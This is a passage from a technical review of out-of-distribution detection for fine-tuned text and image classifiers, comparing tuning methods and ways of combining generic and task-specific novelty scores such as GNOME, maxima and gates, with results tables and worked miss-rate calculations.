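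They designed the method for inputs from other tasks, so the evidence on changes of source comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured FPR95 with and without the extra loss:

| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary tuning | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB | 91.3% | 32.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 | 47.8% | 4.7% |
| Tweets | Jigsaw comments | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Jigsaw comments | Tweets | 96.3% | 96.9% |
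| **Average, new source** | | **81.0%** | **51.7%** |
| News Category | Its other classes | 58.2% | 59.3% |
| AGNews | Its other classes | 64.1% | 67.5% |
| ROSTD | Unknown intents | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| CLINC | Unknown intents | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| **Average, new classes** | | **33.9%** | **37.6%** |

Detection improved while classification quality on the ID data changed by at most 0.6 points. Most of the improvement comes from film reviews, and there is none when Jigsaw is the ID dataset. On inputs from other tasks, the extra loss cut FPR95 from 48.8% to 29.4% for the classifier of short film reviews but raised it from 15.8% to 18.5% for the classifier of newsgroup posts.

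When Zhou and colleagues held out one class at a time, AUROC rose by only about 0.01 on each of two datasets. FPR95 fell from 74.1% to 72.7% on newsgroup posts and rose from 56.1% to 61.3% on a set of questions.

It is unclear why the method helps with new sources, since nothing in the loss refers to the pretrained network. Zhou and colleagues credit the compact, widely separated classes, but compactness alone can't be the explanation. Uppaal and colleagues tuned a model on IMDB for ten epochs with supervised contrastive training, a related method that raises the cosine similarity of texts that share a label and lowers it for other pairs. The average angle between a review and its class centre was 4.2°, compared with 14.3° after ordinary tuning, yet FPR95 against SST-2 was worse, at 80.0% instead of 61.8%. Because tighter clusters don't always improve detection, developers should test the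 margin loss on their own pairs of datasets.

### Adapters and prompts

Parameter-efficient tuning freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of new ones. Dong and colleagues compared two versions, adapters and visual prompts, with full tuning and head-only tuning. Adapters are small networks inserted into each layer, and the layer adds their output to its own. Visual prompts are extra trainable vectors, ten per layer, which the network processes alongside the pieces of the image.

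The table gives results for the energy score. In each cell, the first figure is for two training images per class and the second for the full training set.

| Tuning method | ImageNet-1K, AUROC | ImageNet-1K, accuracy | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.691, 0.911 | 54.9%, 80.1% | 0.616, 0.825 | 21.3%, 84.5% |
| Head only | 0.876, 0.917 | 64.0%, 74.2% | 0.646, 0.848 | 29.7%, 61.1% |
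| Adapters | 0.854, 0.910 | 63.8%, 80.6% | 0.725, 0.849 | 29.4%, 80.6% |
| Prompts | 0.871, 0.902 | 67.6%, 78.6% | 0.775, 0.804 | 31.2%, 82.7% |

On ImageNet-1K, full tuning scores 16 to 18 AUROC points below the other methods with two images per class, but the gap nearly disappears with all the data. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to full tuning destroying general knowledge. Part of it may instead come from a worse classifier, because the energy score depends on the logits and the fully tuned network is 9 to 13 points less accurate.

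Nearest-neighbour detection avoids that problem because it uses only the features. With two images per class, its AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 0.760 after full tuning and 0.859 with the untuned features, so full tuning did damage the features. With all the data, however, full tuning had the best nearest-neighbour AUROC, at 0.904, compared with 0.854 to 0.870 for the other three methods. The argument that adapters and prompts make better detectors therefore applies mainly when labels are scarce.

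These tests do not separate the two kinds of shift. The OOD images for ImageNet-1K differ from it in both class and source. The OOD images for CIFAR-100 come from Tiny-ImageNet, which Dong and colleagues treat as a semantic shift, although it is also a different dataset. Tiny-ImageNet's classes also appear in ImageNet-21K, so the network's pretraining had already included them.

Frozen weights also let developers recover the generic features exactly by switching off the adapters or prompts. Getting both generic and task-specific features still takes two forward passes, but the system stores only one large network. Dong and colleagues' own method joins the two sets of features.

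### Tying the outputs to the pretrained model

Even when a model's weights are frozen, the trained additions can make its outputs drift a good deal. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, penalise this drift directly. They use CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. CLIP can therefore classify without tuning, and its untuned outputs can serve as a reference.

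Their starting point is LoCoOp, a method that replaces the handwritten part of each description with trainable vectors. LoCoOp also uses a form of outlier exposure, with patches of the training images that resemble none of the classes as the outliers. Li, Cao and colleagues add the average difference between the tuned outputs $f_i$ and the untuned ones:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-u)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LoCoOp}}+\lambda\,u\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big|f_i-f_i^{\text{CLIP}}\big| .$$

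Here $u$ is untuned CLIP's confidence in its top class, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. At $u=0.9$, the label loss has a weight of 0.1 and the term that keeps the model close to CLIP has a weight of 0.27. At $u=0.2$, the weights are 0.8 and 0.06. The model stays closer to CLIP where CLIP is confident and learns more from the labels where it isn't. Only training uses the untuned model's outputs, so the finished detector still runs one model.

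The table shows average FPR95 on two groups of tests. The standard group uses ImageNet-1K as the ID data and plants, scenes and textures as the OOD data, with one training image per class. The harder group includes OOD classes that closely resemble the ID classes.

| Model | Standard tests | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 44.5% | 45.4% |
| LoCoOp | 40.5% | 56.1% |
| LoCoOp tied to CLIP, same weight for every image | 40.3% | 45.8% |
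| LoCoOp tied to CLIP, weighted by confidence | 38.3% | 46.2% |

LoCoOp improved on the standard tests but lost almost 11 points on the harder ones. The tie recovered nearly all of that loss but did not beat untuned CLIP. On three of the five harder tests, the tied model's AUROC matched untuned CLIP's to four digits, which suggests that tuning had almost no effect there. The tied model's accuracy on ImageNet-1K was 66.7% with one image per class and 70.3% with sixteen, about one point lower than LoCoOp's.

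The paper also derives an upper bound on the error that includes the distance between the tuned model and the reference. A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error, so the test results are better evidence. They support tying the tuned model's outputs to the reference's when the pretrained model is already a good detector. Untuned CLIP is a good detector partly because it receives the class names, which RoBERTa's generic features do not include.

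### Separate features for the label and the background

All of these methods use one set of features for both purposes. Chen and colleagues suggested separating task-agnostic from task-specific features inside one tuned model but left this to future work. With images, the separation can be done fairly directly, because the object and its background usually occupy different parts of the image.

Ding and Pang (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Disentangled Foreground and Background Features*, start from an ordinary classifier with $K$ classes and proceed as follows:

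1. For every position in a training image, they compute how strongly the features there support the correct class, and scale the results to run from 0 to 1.
2. They label positions at or above 0.5 with the image's class and the rest as background.
3. They train a network to predict these labels position by position, with background as class $K+1$.
4. They average the features over all positions, which turns the network into an image classifier without further training.

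The last step works because the final layer is linear. If $g_j$ is the feature vector at position $j$ of $n$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(w_c^\top g_j+b_c\big)=w_c^\top\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}g_j\Big)+b_c ,$$

so the logit of the averaged features equals the average of the logits. Any existing score can use the first $K$ logits, and the background logit supplies a second score from the same forward pass. Ding and Pang report that adding it improved four existing detectors.

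The background logit depends on how much of an image looks like background, so it should help detect a picture of bare texture, which contains no object. It is less likely to help with a familiar object photographed in a new style, because the object still fills as much of the picture as before.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, find background positions in a similar way but use them for the opposite purpose. They treat a position as background if the classifier gives the correct class a probability below a small threshold, 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Further training then penalises long feature vectors at those positions:

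$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{background}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\max\big(\lVert g_j\rVert-\mu,\ 0\big).$$

$S$ is the set of background positions and $\mu$ is the length allowed without penalty. The network learns to respond weakly to branches, grass or sky, so the branches around an unfamiliar animal no longer lead it to assign a confident label. In their measurements, the feature vectors of real OOD images also became shorter. This approach suits a detector that should flag new classes but tolerate new settings, because it reduces the information that would reveal a new background.

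*Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhao and Cao, 2022) trains a second network to predict the same labels from features unlike those of the first, so that the pair captures information the first network ignored. This method does not depend on position, but it requires two networks and so loses the advantage of a single model.

Text has no easy equivalent of a background region. In a film review, the same words can convey both the sentiment and the website's style, so developers can't simply mark some words as style and the rest as content.

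### What each option buys and costs

The table shows the change in FPR95 relative to ordinary full tuning for each kind of shift in text. All results use the Mahalanobis distance, and negative numbers are improvements. The first row compares one epoch with ten on single dataset pairs from Uppaal and colleagues, and the other rows are averages from Chen and colleagues.

| Option | New source, points | New classes, points |
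|---|---|---|
| Stopping after one epoch | −36.4 | +14.7 |
| Training only the head | −51.1 | +36.8 |
| RecAdam | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Faster-learning head | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Linear probing, then tuning | −20.7 | +7.7 |
| Supervised contrastive loss | +1.6 | +4.3 |
| Margin loss | −29.3 | +3.7 |

The margin loss beats linear probing followed by tuning on both shifts. On these averages, it is the best choice when new classes make up between about 40% and 80% of the OOD texts. Above 80%, the faster-learning head misses fewer OOD texts. Below 40%, generic features do better than any tuned network, but keeping them in a single model requires training only the head, which lowers accuracy.

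For image models, adapters or prompts are the better starting point when there are only a few labelled examples per class. If the untuned model already detects out-of-distribution inputs well, it also makes sense to keep the tuned model's outputs close to the pretrained ones. With plenty of labels, neither adapters nor prompts have a clear advantage over full tuning. None of the image experiments isolates the effect of a change in image source, so developers concerned about such a change would have to measure its effect themselves.

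Even with the margin loss, FPR95 on new sources is about 22 points higher than with the generic features of the same pretrained network. The extra computation for a second forward pass is easier to justify where that difference matters.

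## Averaging a generic and a task-specific score

A system that runs both the pretrained network and its tuned copy gets two novelty scores for each input but has to make one decision. Chen and colleagues put the two scores, both Mahalanobis distances, on the same scale and average them. They call the result GNOME, short for "general textual OOD measurement score".

### Building the score

Developers build GNOME in four steps:

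1. They compute the class means and shared covariance from the ID training texts twice, once with generic features and once with tuned ones.
2. They compute both distances for every ID validation text, and record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each distance.
3. For a new input, they compute both distances, subtract the recorded mean from each and divide by the recorded standard deviation.
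4. They average the two results.

$$s_{\text{GNOME}}(x)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s_{\text{gen}}(x)-\mu_{\text{gen}}}{\sigma_{\text{gen}}}+\frac{s_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\mu_{\text{tuned}}}{\sigma_{\text{tuned}}}\right)$$

The method involves no further training and no OOD examples. Beyond what the two distances already need, developers store only four numbers.

Suppose that on the film-review classifier's validation texts, the generic distances have a mean of 760 and a standard deviation of 60, and the tuned distances have a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 400. The classifier then receives three inputs: a tweet about a film, a plot summary posted as a review (in the usual style but neither positive nor negative), and a sarcastic but genuine review from the training website.

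| Input | Generic distance | Tuned distance | Generic, standardised | Tuned, standardised | GNOME | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet, strange style | 1060 | 840 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 2.55 | 950 |
| Plot summary, new class | 790 | 2600 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.50 | 1695 |
| Sarcastic review, ID | 760 | 1600 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1180 |

GNOME ranks both OOD inputs well above the sarcastic review. The raw average ranks the sarcastic review above the tweet because it equals $780+30\,z_{\text{gen}}+200\,z_{\text{tuned}}$, where the $z$ values are the standardised distances. One standard deviation of tuned distance therefore counts almost seven times as much as one of generic distance. Standardising preserves the order of the inputs under each score, so it doesn't change either score's AUROC, only how much each score contributes to the average.

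The means and standard deviations should come from validation texts because fine-tuning pulls the training texts towards their class means. If the tuned distances of the training texts had a mean of 760 and a standard deviation of only 200, the sarcastic review's standardised tuned distance would be 4.2 instead of 2.0, and tuned distances would dominate the average again. *CORE* (2026) combines a confidence score with a feature score in the same way but takes its statistics from the training data, which is riskier when the network is heavily tuned.

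A few garbled validation texts can cause the opposite problem by inflating one score's standard deviation, which reduces that score's weight for every input. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) standardise using only correctly classified validation images, which probably removes some outliers.

### The price of averaging

Averaging two scores weakens a signal that appears in only one of them. To see by how much, suppose that on ID inputs the two standardised scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An OOD input shifts the mean of one or both scores without changing their spread. Every detector below uses a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it misses. $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$.

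With one score, the threshold is 1.645, because $\Phi(1.645)=0.95$. If OOD inputs shift the score by 3, the detector misses $\Phi(1.645-3)$, or 9%, of them. It misses 95% if they do not shift the score at all.

**The mean.** The average of two independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, so its threshold is $1.645\times0.707\approx1.163$. A shift of 3 in one score raises the average by 1.5. The average therefore misses

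$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.163-1.5}{0.707}\right)=\Phi(-0.48)\approx 32\%.$$

**The maximum.** Instead of averaging, a detector can use the larger of the two standardised scores. It accepts an input only if both scores lie below its threshold $t$, so $\Phi(t)^2=0.95$ and $t\approx1.95$. With a shift of 3 in one score, it misses

$$\Phi(1.95-3)\,\Phi(1.95)\approx0.148\times0.975\approx14\%.$$

The same formulas give the miss rates for other shifts:

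| Shift in score A, score B | A alone | B alone | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 9% | 95% | 32% | 14% |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 56% | 56% | 32% | 46% |
| 3, −1 | 9% | 99.6% | 59% | 15% |

The mean's miss rate depends only on the sum of the shifts, so it is 32% in both of the first two rows. If only one score shifts, the mean misses more than three times as many inputs as that score alone, but if both shift equally, it misses far fewer than either score alone. With a total shift of 3, the maximum works better than the mean once one score shifts about three and a half times as far as the other, roughly 2.3 against 0.7.

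The mean and the maximum both work better than a single score when it is not known in advance which score the OOD inputs will shift. For example, if half the OOD inputs shift A by 3 and the other half shift B by 3, either score alone misses 52% of them, the mean misses 32% and the maximum misses 14%.

The last row of the table covers inputs that look unusual to one network and unusually typical to the other. For example, a tweet that reads "Loved it!" may be far from the reviews in generic features, yet closer to the positive class mean in tuned features than most real reviews are. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case, in which the two scores shift by 1 and −1. Their sum then has exactly the same distribution for OOD inputs as for ID inputs, so a detector that uses it does no better than chance. *CORE*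 justifies adding its two scores as a logical "or", which flags an input if either score is anomalous, but the maximum is closer to an "or" because in a sum a low score can cancel a high one.

Adding scores that don't shift makes out-of-distribution inputs easier to miss. If five independent scores are combined and only one shifts by 3, the mean misses 62% of these inputs and the maximum misses 24%. This may partly explain why adding scores sometimes made detection worse in the experiments of *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025).

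Statisticians face the same choice when combining p-values. The p-value of a novelty score is the probability that an ID input would score at least as high. Stouffer's method converts the p-values to standard normal scores and adds them, much as GNOME adds standardised distances. Tippett's method keeps only the smallest p-value, which is equivalent to taking the maximum score when both scores have the same distribution. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) describes settings in which each method is the most powerful test, so neither is better in general. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the smallest p-value to combine several image networks. Tippett's method suits this case because the networks' strengths are uneven. DINOv2, for example, is the best of them at detecting new classes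 but hardly responds to corrupted images.

### Correlated scores

The two distances come from the same text, so they are unlikely to be independent. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, give a formula that allows for this. If $\Delta_{\text{gen}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{tuned}}$ are the shifts, $\rho$ is the correlation of the scores on ID inputs and $\gamma$ is the weight on the generic score, then OOD inputs lie this many ID standard deviations above ID inputs on average:

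$$d(\gamma)=\frac{\gamma\,\Delta_{\text{gen}}+(1-\gamma)\,\Delta_{\text{tuned}}}{\sqrt{\gamma^2+(1-\gamma)^2+2\gamma(1-\gamma)\rho}} .$$

With equal weights and a total shift of 3, the miss rate is 32% at $\rho=0$, 47% at $\rho=0.5$ and 19% at $\rho=-0.3$. Positive correlation raises the miss rate because a familiar text that looks odd on one score tends to look odd on the other, so averaging cancels less of the ordinary variation.

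Developers can measure the correlation with only ID data, before deciding whether a second score is worthwhile. Published values vary widely. *CORE* reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 between its two scores. Javid and colleagues find correlations of −0.10 to −0.37 between two scores from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. One score is the error in the cleaned image, and the other is how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in the input.

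### Why the weights stay equal

GNOME gives each score a weight of one half. Chen and colleagues do not tune the weights because they assume that no OOD data is available, and the formula for $d(\gamma)$ shows why tuning would need it. With independent scores, the best weight on the generic score is

$$\gamma^*=\frac{\Delta_{\text{gen}}}{\Delta_{\text{gen}}+\Delta_{\text{tuned}}},$$

so it depends on the shifts, which no amount of ID data reveals.

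Suppose that texts from a new source shift the generic score by 4 and the tuned score by 1, and that texts from a new class do the reverse. The miss rates for three weights are then:

| Weight on the generic score | New source | New class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, best for the new source | 0.7% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.2, best for the new class | 38% | 0.7% |

Tuning the weight on the right kind of shift improves detection by about two points, but tuning it on the wrong kind worsens it by 35. With in-distribution data, developers can at most find the weight that makes the score least variable on familiar inputs. For two standardised scores, that weight is always one half, whatever their correlation.

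Chen and colleagues note that a user with prior knowledge of the OOD data can train the weights. For example, a hundred tweets would be enough to estimate both shifts roughly, but the resulting weights would suit tweets and could work poorly for a new class.

Javid and colleagues replace the unknown OOD inputs with stand-ins, which they make by rotating ID images or flipping them upside down. They measure how far each score shifts on the stand-ins and put those shifts into the formula for the best weight. For four image datasets, the weight on the reconstruction error was between 0.21 and 0.51, and the rest went to the internal features' reaction. Their detector's average AUROC over twelve pairs was 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method. That gain includes the benefit of a new kind of score, so it does not show how much the weighting contributed.

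Using artificial out-of-distribution text to choose the weight would bring back the original problem. Shortening reviews or removing their punctuation imitates a change of source, so it would shift the weight towards the generic score. Imitating a new class requires leaving out an existing class and fine-tuning again, which doesn't work for a two-class classifier because only one class would remain.

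*GOOD* (2025) sets the weights from the incoming data. It compares the nearest-neighbour distances of a whole test set with those of held-out ID images, and gives the feature distance more weight when these distances differ more. This requires a batch of inputs, so it does not suit a detector that must classify each input as it arrives.

Shin and Kim fix the weights in advance, giving a new distance half the weight of an existing detector's score because they think the established score deserves more trust. The new distance measures how unusual an image is for its predicted class, using only the 16 feature directions most active in that class. They tested it with 18 detectors on seven image networks, and in all 126 combinations it raised AUROC on new classes that resemble the training classes.

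Their results also show that adding a weak score can dilute a strong one. On pictures of bare textures, the new distance is weak by itself, with an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.78 on transformer networks. On two of those networks, adding it lowered the AUROC of nine of the 18 detectors, though no loss on any dataset exceeded about 1.8 points. Giving the second score a low weight limits this kind of loss, but it would be a poor choice for generic and tuned text features, where each score is the strong one for a different shift.

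### Results on text

GNOME had an average FPR95 of 36.5% on the eight text pairs of Chen and colleagues, compared with 50.3% for the generic distance and 57.4% for the tuned one. The average hides how it got there:

| ID data | OOD data | GNOME | Better single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB | 0.04% | 0.01%, generic |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 | 8.24% | 1.54%, generic |
| Tweets | Jigsaw comments | 53.36% | 44.40%, generic |
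| Jigsaw comments | Tweets | 85.88% | 73.65%, generic |
| News Category | Its other classes | 64.81% | 58.16%, tuned |
| AGNews | Its other classes | 63.25% | 64.06%, tuned |
| ROSTD | Unknown intents | 1.47% | 1.06%, tuned |
| CLINC | Unknown intents | 14.94% | 12.26%, tuned |

GNOME is worse than the better single score on seven of the eight pairs and better by less than a point on the eighth. It has a better overall average than either single score because it is never far behind the better one, while each single score fails badly on half the pairs. The average FPR95 would be 31.9% if someone always picked the better score and 75.8% if they always picked the worse one. GNOME's average is 4.6 points above the lower figure, but using it removes the risk of picking the wrong score.

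News Category, the news pair with the larger loss, gives a rough check on the normal model. The generic distance has an AUROC of 0.575 there, and the tuned distance 0.834. Under the model, a score with shift $\Delta$ has an AUROC of $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$, so the shifts are about 0.27 and 1.37. Averaging two independent scores with those shifts should give an AUROC of 0.79. GNOME's was 0.755, so averaging lowered the AUROC from that of the tuned distance by about twice as much as the model predicts. A correlation of about 0.4 between the distances would explain the difference, but non-normal distances might also explain it. Javid and colleagues ran a similar check that included the measured correlation, and the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.037 over 14 image pairs.

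Averaging is better suited to the cross-task tests, where the OOD texts come from datasets for other tasks, because both class and source change. With short film reviews as the ID data, GNOME had an FPR95 of 26.0%, compared with 35.8% for the generic distance and 48.8% for the tuned one. With newsgroup posts as the ID data, GNOME and the generic distance both had an FPR95 of 0.01%. Averaged over the two ID datasets, the FPR95 was 13.0% for GNOME and 17.9% for the generic distance. The film-review result resembles the row of the earlier table where both scores shift by 1.5 and their mean does better than either score.

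The advantage over generic features depends on how developers turn token vectors into one vector for the text. These are averages over the eight pairs:

| Vector for the generic features | Generic distance alone | GNOME |
|---|---|---|
| Marker token, last layer | 50.3% | 36.5% |
| Average of all tokens, last layer | 46.3% | 35.9% |
| Average of all tokens, first and last layers | 41.8% | 35.9% |

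Better pooling improves the generic distance by almost 9 points and GNOME by less than one, which shrinks GNOME's lead from 14 points to 6. GNOME presumably gains less because its tuned distance already detects the new classes that better pooling helps the generic distance detect. The 6-point lead is the fairer estimate of what the tuned distance adds, since developers who rely on generic features alone have good reason to pool them well.

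GNOME also had the lowest average with two other networks. With BERT-base it averaged 51.0%, compared with 59.1% for the better single distance. With RoBERTa-large it averaged 44.9%, compared with 59.0%. On new sources with RoBERTa-large, its 54.1% was lower than even the generic distance's 58.7%. Replacing Mahalanobis distances with nearest-neighbour distances in both networks gave similar results.

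### Normalisation, and mean against maximum

Chen and colleagues repeated the tests without standardising the distances, and with the maximum in place of the mean:

| Distances | Rule | New source | New classes | Cross-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | Mean | 36.9% | 36.1% | 13.0% |
| Standardised | Maximum | 38.3% | 37.9% | 14.0% |
| Raw | Mean | 44.0% | 33.3% | 20.5% |
| Raw | Maximum | 45.3% | 33.9% | 24.8% |

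Without standardisation, detection improves by about 3 points on new classes and worsens by about 7 on new sources and cross-task inputs. One would expect this pattern if tuned distances vary more than generic ones, as in the worked example. On cross-task inputs, the unstandardised mean does worse than the generic distance alone. Rescaling each distance by its smallest and largest values also does worse than standardising, probably because it depends on the most extreme validation texts.

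The mean beats the maximum by 1 to 2 points on all three kinds of test. The maximum did better in the earlier calculation, missing 14% where the mean missed 32%, because that calculation assumed that OOD inputs leave one score completely unchanged. Real OOD inputs rarely do. Tuned features have an average AUROC of 0.723 on new sources, and generic features 0.742 on new classes, both well above guessing.

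Converting the average AUROCs into shifts gives about 2.1 and 0.8 for a new source, and 0.9 and 1.7 for a new class. In both cases the ratio between the shifts is below three and a half, the point at which the maximum becomes better than the mean. For these shifts, the normal model predicts that the mean misses 33% of texts from new sources and the maximum misses 38%. For new classes, it predicts that the mean misses 42% and the maximum 51%. The mean also does better in the measured results, but by less than the model predicts. This comparison is only rough because the AUROCs are averaged over very different datasets.

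*DCSO* (2019), a paper on combining outlier detectors, cites an earlier finding that averaging scores brings limited gains, while taking the maximum is riskier but can bring larger ones. For generic and tuned distances on text, the mean is the better default. The maximum is worth testing when one score's AUROC on the expected shift is close to 0.5 and the other's is high.

### Comparison with ensembles of tuned models

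Averaging several detectors often helps even when they are all of the same kind, because their random errors partly cancel. GNOME's gain might therefore come from using a second network at all. To check, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained network several times with different random seeds and summed the scores:

| Detector | Forward passes | New source | New classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
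| One tuned model, Mahalanobis | 1 | 81.0% | 33.9% | 57.4% |
| Two tuned models, Mahalanobis | 2 | 81.4% | 30.8% | 56.1% |
| Five tuned models, Mahalanobis | 5 | 80.6% | 30.1% | 55.4% |
| Five tuned models, maximum softmax | 5 | 88.4% | 48.8% | 68.6% |
| GNOME | 2 | 36.9% | 36.1% | 36.5% |

Using five tuned models instead of one reduces the average FPR95 by only 2 points. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one tuned model five times with random units switched off, does no better, at 70.8%. GNOME gets a much larger gain from two passes, so the gain must come from the different features, not the number of models.

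The separate columns show that extra tuned models help on new classes but do almost nothing on new sources. On new classes, each model carries some signal, and averaging removes noise. But all five models learned the same labels from the same texts, so they lost much the same information about source. Each score barely responds to a tweet, so their average barely responds either.

However, using a second tuned model also takes two passes and does about 5 points better than GNOME on new classes. Developers who expect almost only new classes would do better to use the second tuned model.

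Shin and Kim ran a comparable control for images. On one vision transformer, adding their new distance raised a detector's AUROC on new classes by 6.5 points on average, while adding an established detector raised it by 3.9. They also added the new distance to 714 combinations, each made up of two existing detectors and one network, and the AUROC on new classes rose every time. Here too, the gain depended on information that the existing scores lacked.

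### When the average is worth using

Averaging suits developers who want to flag every shift. If they want to flag new classes but not new styles, the generic distance is counterproductive, because it raises the score of every tweet that the classifier could have labelled correctly. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, since the tweet and the plot summary in the worked example get nearly the same score.

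For developers who want both kinds of flag, the best choice depends on the share of OOD texts that come from new classes. By Chen and colleagues' averages, the generic distance alone lets through the fewest OOD texts when that share is below about 17%, and the tuned distance alone does when it is above about 95%. Between those limits, GNOME does better than either distance alone, but above about 89%, two tuned models beat GNOME with the same amount of compute. The lower limit falls from 17% to about 12% when the generic features are pooled over the first and last layers, so developers would need to recompute these limits with their own features.

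Averaging cannot detect outliers well on a pair of datasets where both scores are weak. When Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments are the familiar texts, GNOME accepts 86% of the tweets as familiar, because the two scores contain little signal and averaging dilutes it.

GNOME also needs a second forward pass, but the two passes are independent and can run in parallel, which limits the delay. GNOME requires almost no more computation than a detector that uses only generic features, because the tuned network has to run anyway to produce the label.

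Developers should store both standardised distances as well as their average. The tweet and the plot summary have averages of 2.55 and 2.50, which are too close for a reviewer to tell the two cases apart. The tweet's separate distances of 5.0 and 0.1 suggest an unfamiliar style, while the summary's 0.5 and 4.5 suggest an unfamiliar class.

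## Combining by gate, joined features or likelihood ratio

Averaging the two scores can let a low score on one set of features offset a high score on the other. Developers can avoid this by applying the scores one after the other. They can also join the two feature vectors before scoring or, with language models, subtract the generic model's score from the tuned model's.

### A gate on generic features

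In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues use generic features only to decide whether an image belongs to the right domain. A detector built on the tuned network handles the images that pass. They call the first stage a domain filter, and it works as follows:

1. Run every training image through an untuned DINOv2 and store the features.
2. Compute each training image's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour among the training images, and set the filter's threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
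3. For a new image, compute the distance to its 50th nearest training image. If it exceeds the threshold, flag the image and stop.
4. Otherwise, compute a novelty score from the tuned network and flag the image if that score exceeds a second threshold.

In some of the experiments, the classifier is a ResNet-50 rather than a tuned DINOv2, so the two stages use unrelated networks.

Yang and colleagues argue against averaging the generic and tuned scores because they differ so much in quality. On images from other domains, the weak tuned score would make the average worse than the strong generic score alone. On held-out classes, the generic score is the weak one and would worsen the average in the same way. With a gate, the generic score determines the result for images from other domains and has almost no influence on the rest.

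They do not compare the gate with an average, and averaging does not always do worse than the better single score. Their mean AUROCs for nearest-neighbour distances in DINOv2 can be converted into shifts under the normal model used earlier for averaging. If the generic and tuned distances were independent, their average would have an AUROC of about 0.78 on held-out classes and 0.998 on other domains, slightly above the better single scores of 0.758 and 0.996. The gain on held-out classes disappears once the correlation between the distances exceeds about 0.2.

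The same model shows how a gate divides its errors. Suppose the two scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the detector may flag 5% of ID inputs in total. The filter flags 1%, so its threshold is 2.33. The second stage must then accept 0.95/0.99, or 96%, of what remains, which puts its threshold at 1.75. If an OOD input shifts only the generic score by 3, the gate misses

$$\Phi(2.33-3)\,\Phi(1.75)\approx 0.25\times0.96\approx 24\%$$

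of such inputs. If it shifts only the tuned score by 3, the gate misses $0.99\times\Phi(1.75-3)$, or about 10%.

| Shift in generic score, tuned score | Mean | Maximum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 32% | 14% | 24% |
| 0, 3 | 32% | 14% | 10% |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 32% | 46% | 48% |

Taking the maximum is equivalent to using a gate whose two stages each flag about 2.5% of ID inputs. Lowering the filter's share to 1% keeps the tuned score's miss rate closer to the 9% it would have alone, but makes the generic score miss more. This tradeoff is worthwhile when foreign inputs shift the generic score by much more than 3, as they often do with images.

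### What the gate achieves on images

The clearest result comes from slides of colon tissue, with a ResNet-50 classifier and ReAct as the second-stage detector. ReAct is a variant of the energy score that first caps unusually large activations. The error rate is again the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. The gate cut this rate from 61.2% to 0.7% for images from other domains, and from 41.0% to 0.4% for chest X-rays, another kind of medical image. For held-out tissue classes, the rate rose only slightly, from 39.0% to 40.6%.

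The averages over ten datasets show a similar pattern:

| Tuned network and second score | Held-out classes, without and with gate | Other domains, without and with gate |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 61.9%, 65.2% | 25.4%, 3.2% |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 62.5%, 62.1% | 18.5%, 2.9% |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 64.4%, 64.3% | 25.8%, 2.5% |
| ResNet-50, ReAct | 71.9%, 72.3% | 47.7%, 4.1% |
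| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 59.9%, 60.0% | 16.2%, 11.8% |

False alarms on held-out classes sometimes rise considerably when the filter is added. With nearest neighbours on a tuned DINOv2, they rose from 69.7% to 82.6% on playing cards and from 77.6% to 87.5% on butterflies. The algorithm itself cannot explain such increases, because the filter flags only about 1% of familiar images and never makes the detector accept an image it would otherwise flag. False alarms should therefore rise by about one point at most.

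This may be because Yang and colleagues chose the detectors' settings using validation images from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, as OOD examples. Once the filter rejects those photographs, they are little help in choosing settings for the second stage. Developers should therefore choose the second detector's settings before adding the gate, preferably using held-out classes. Tiny-ImageNet is also one of the eight sets of images from other domains in the final test, so the result on that set is somewhat optimistic.

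The 11.8% in the last row is also puzzling, because the generic distance alone reaches 0.9% and the second score should not matter for an image the filter has already rejected. The evaluation needs one ranking of all images, so the cause may be how the software merged the two stages. Giving every rejected image a higher novelty score than any accepted one avoids this problem.

### Training outliers and the floor on false alarms

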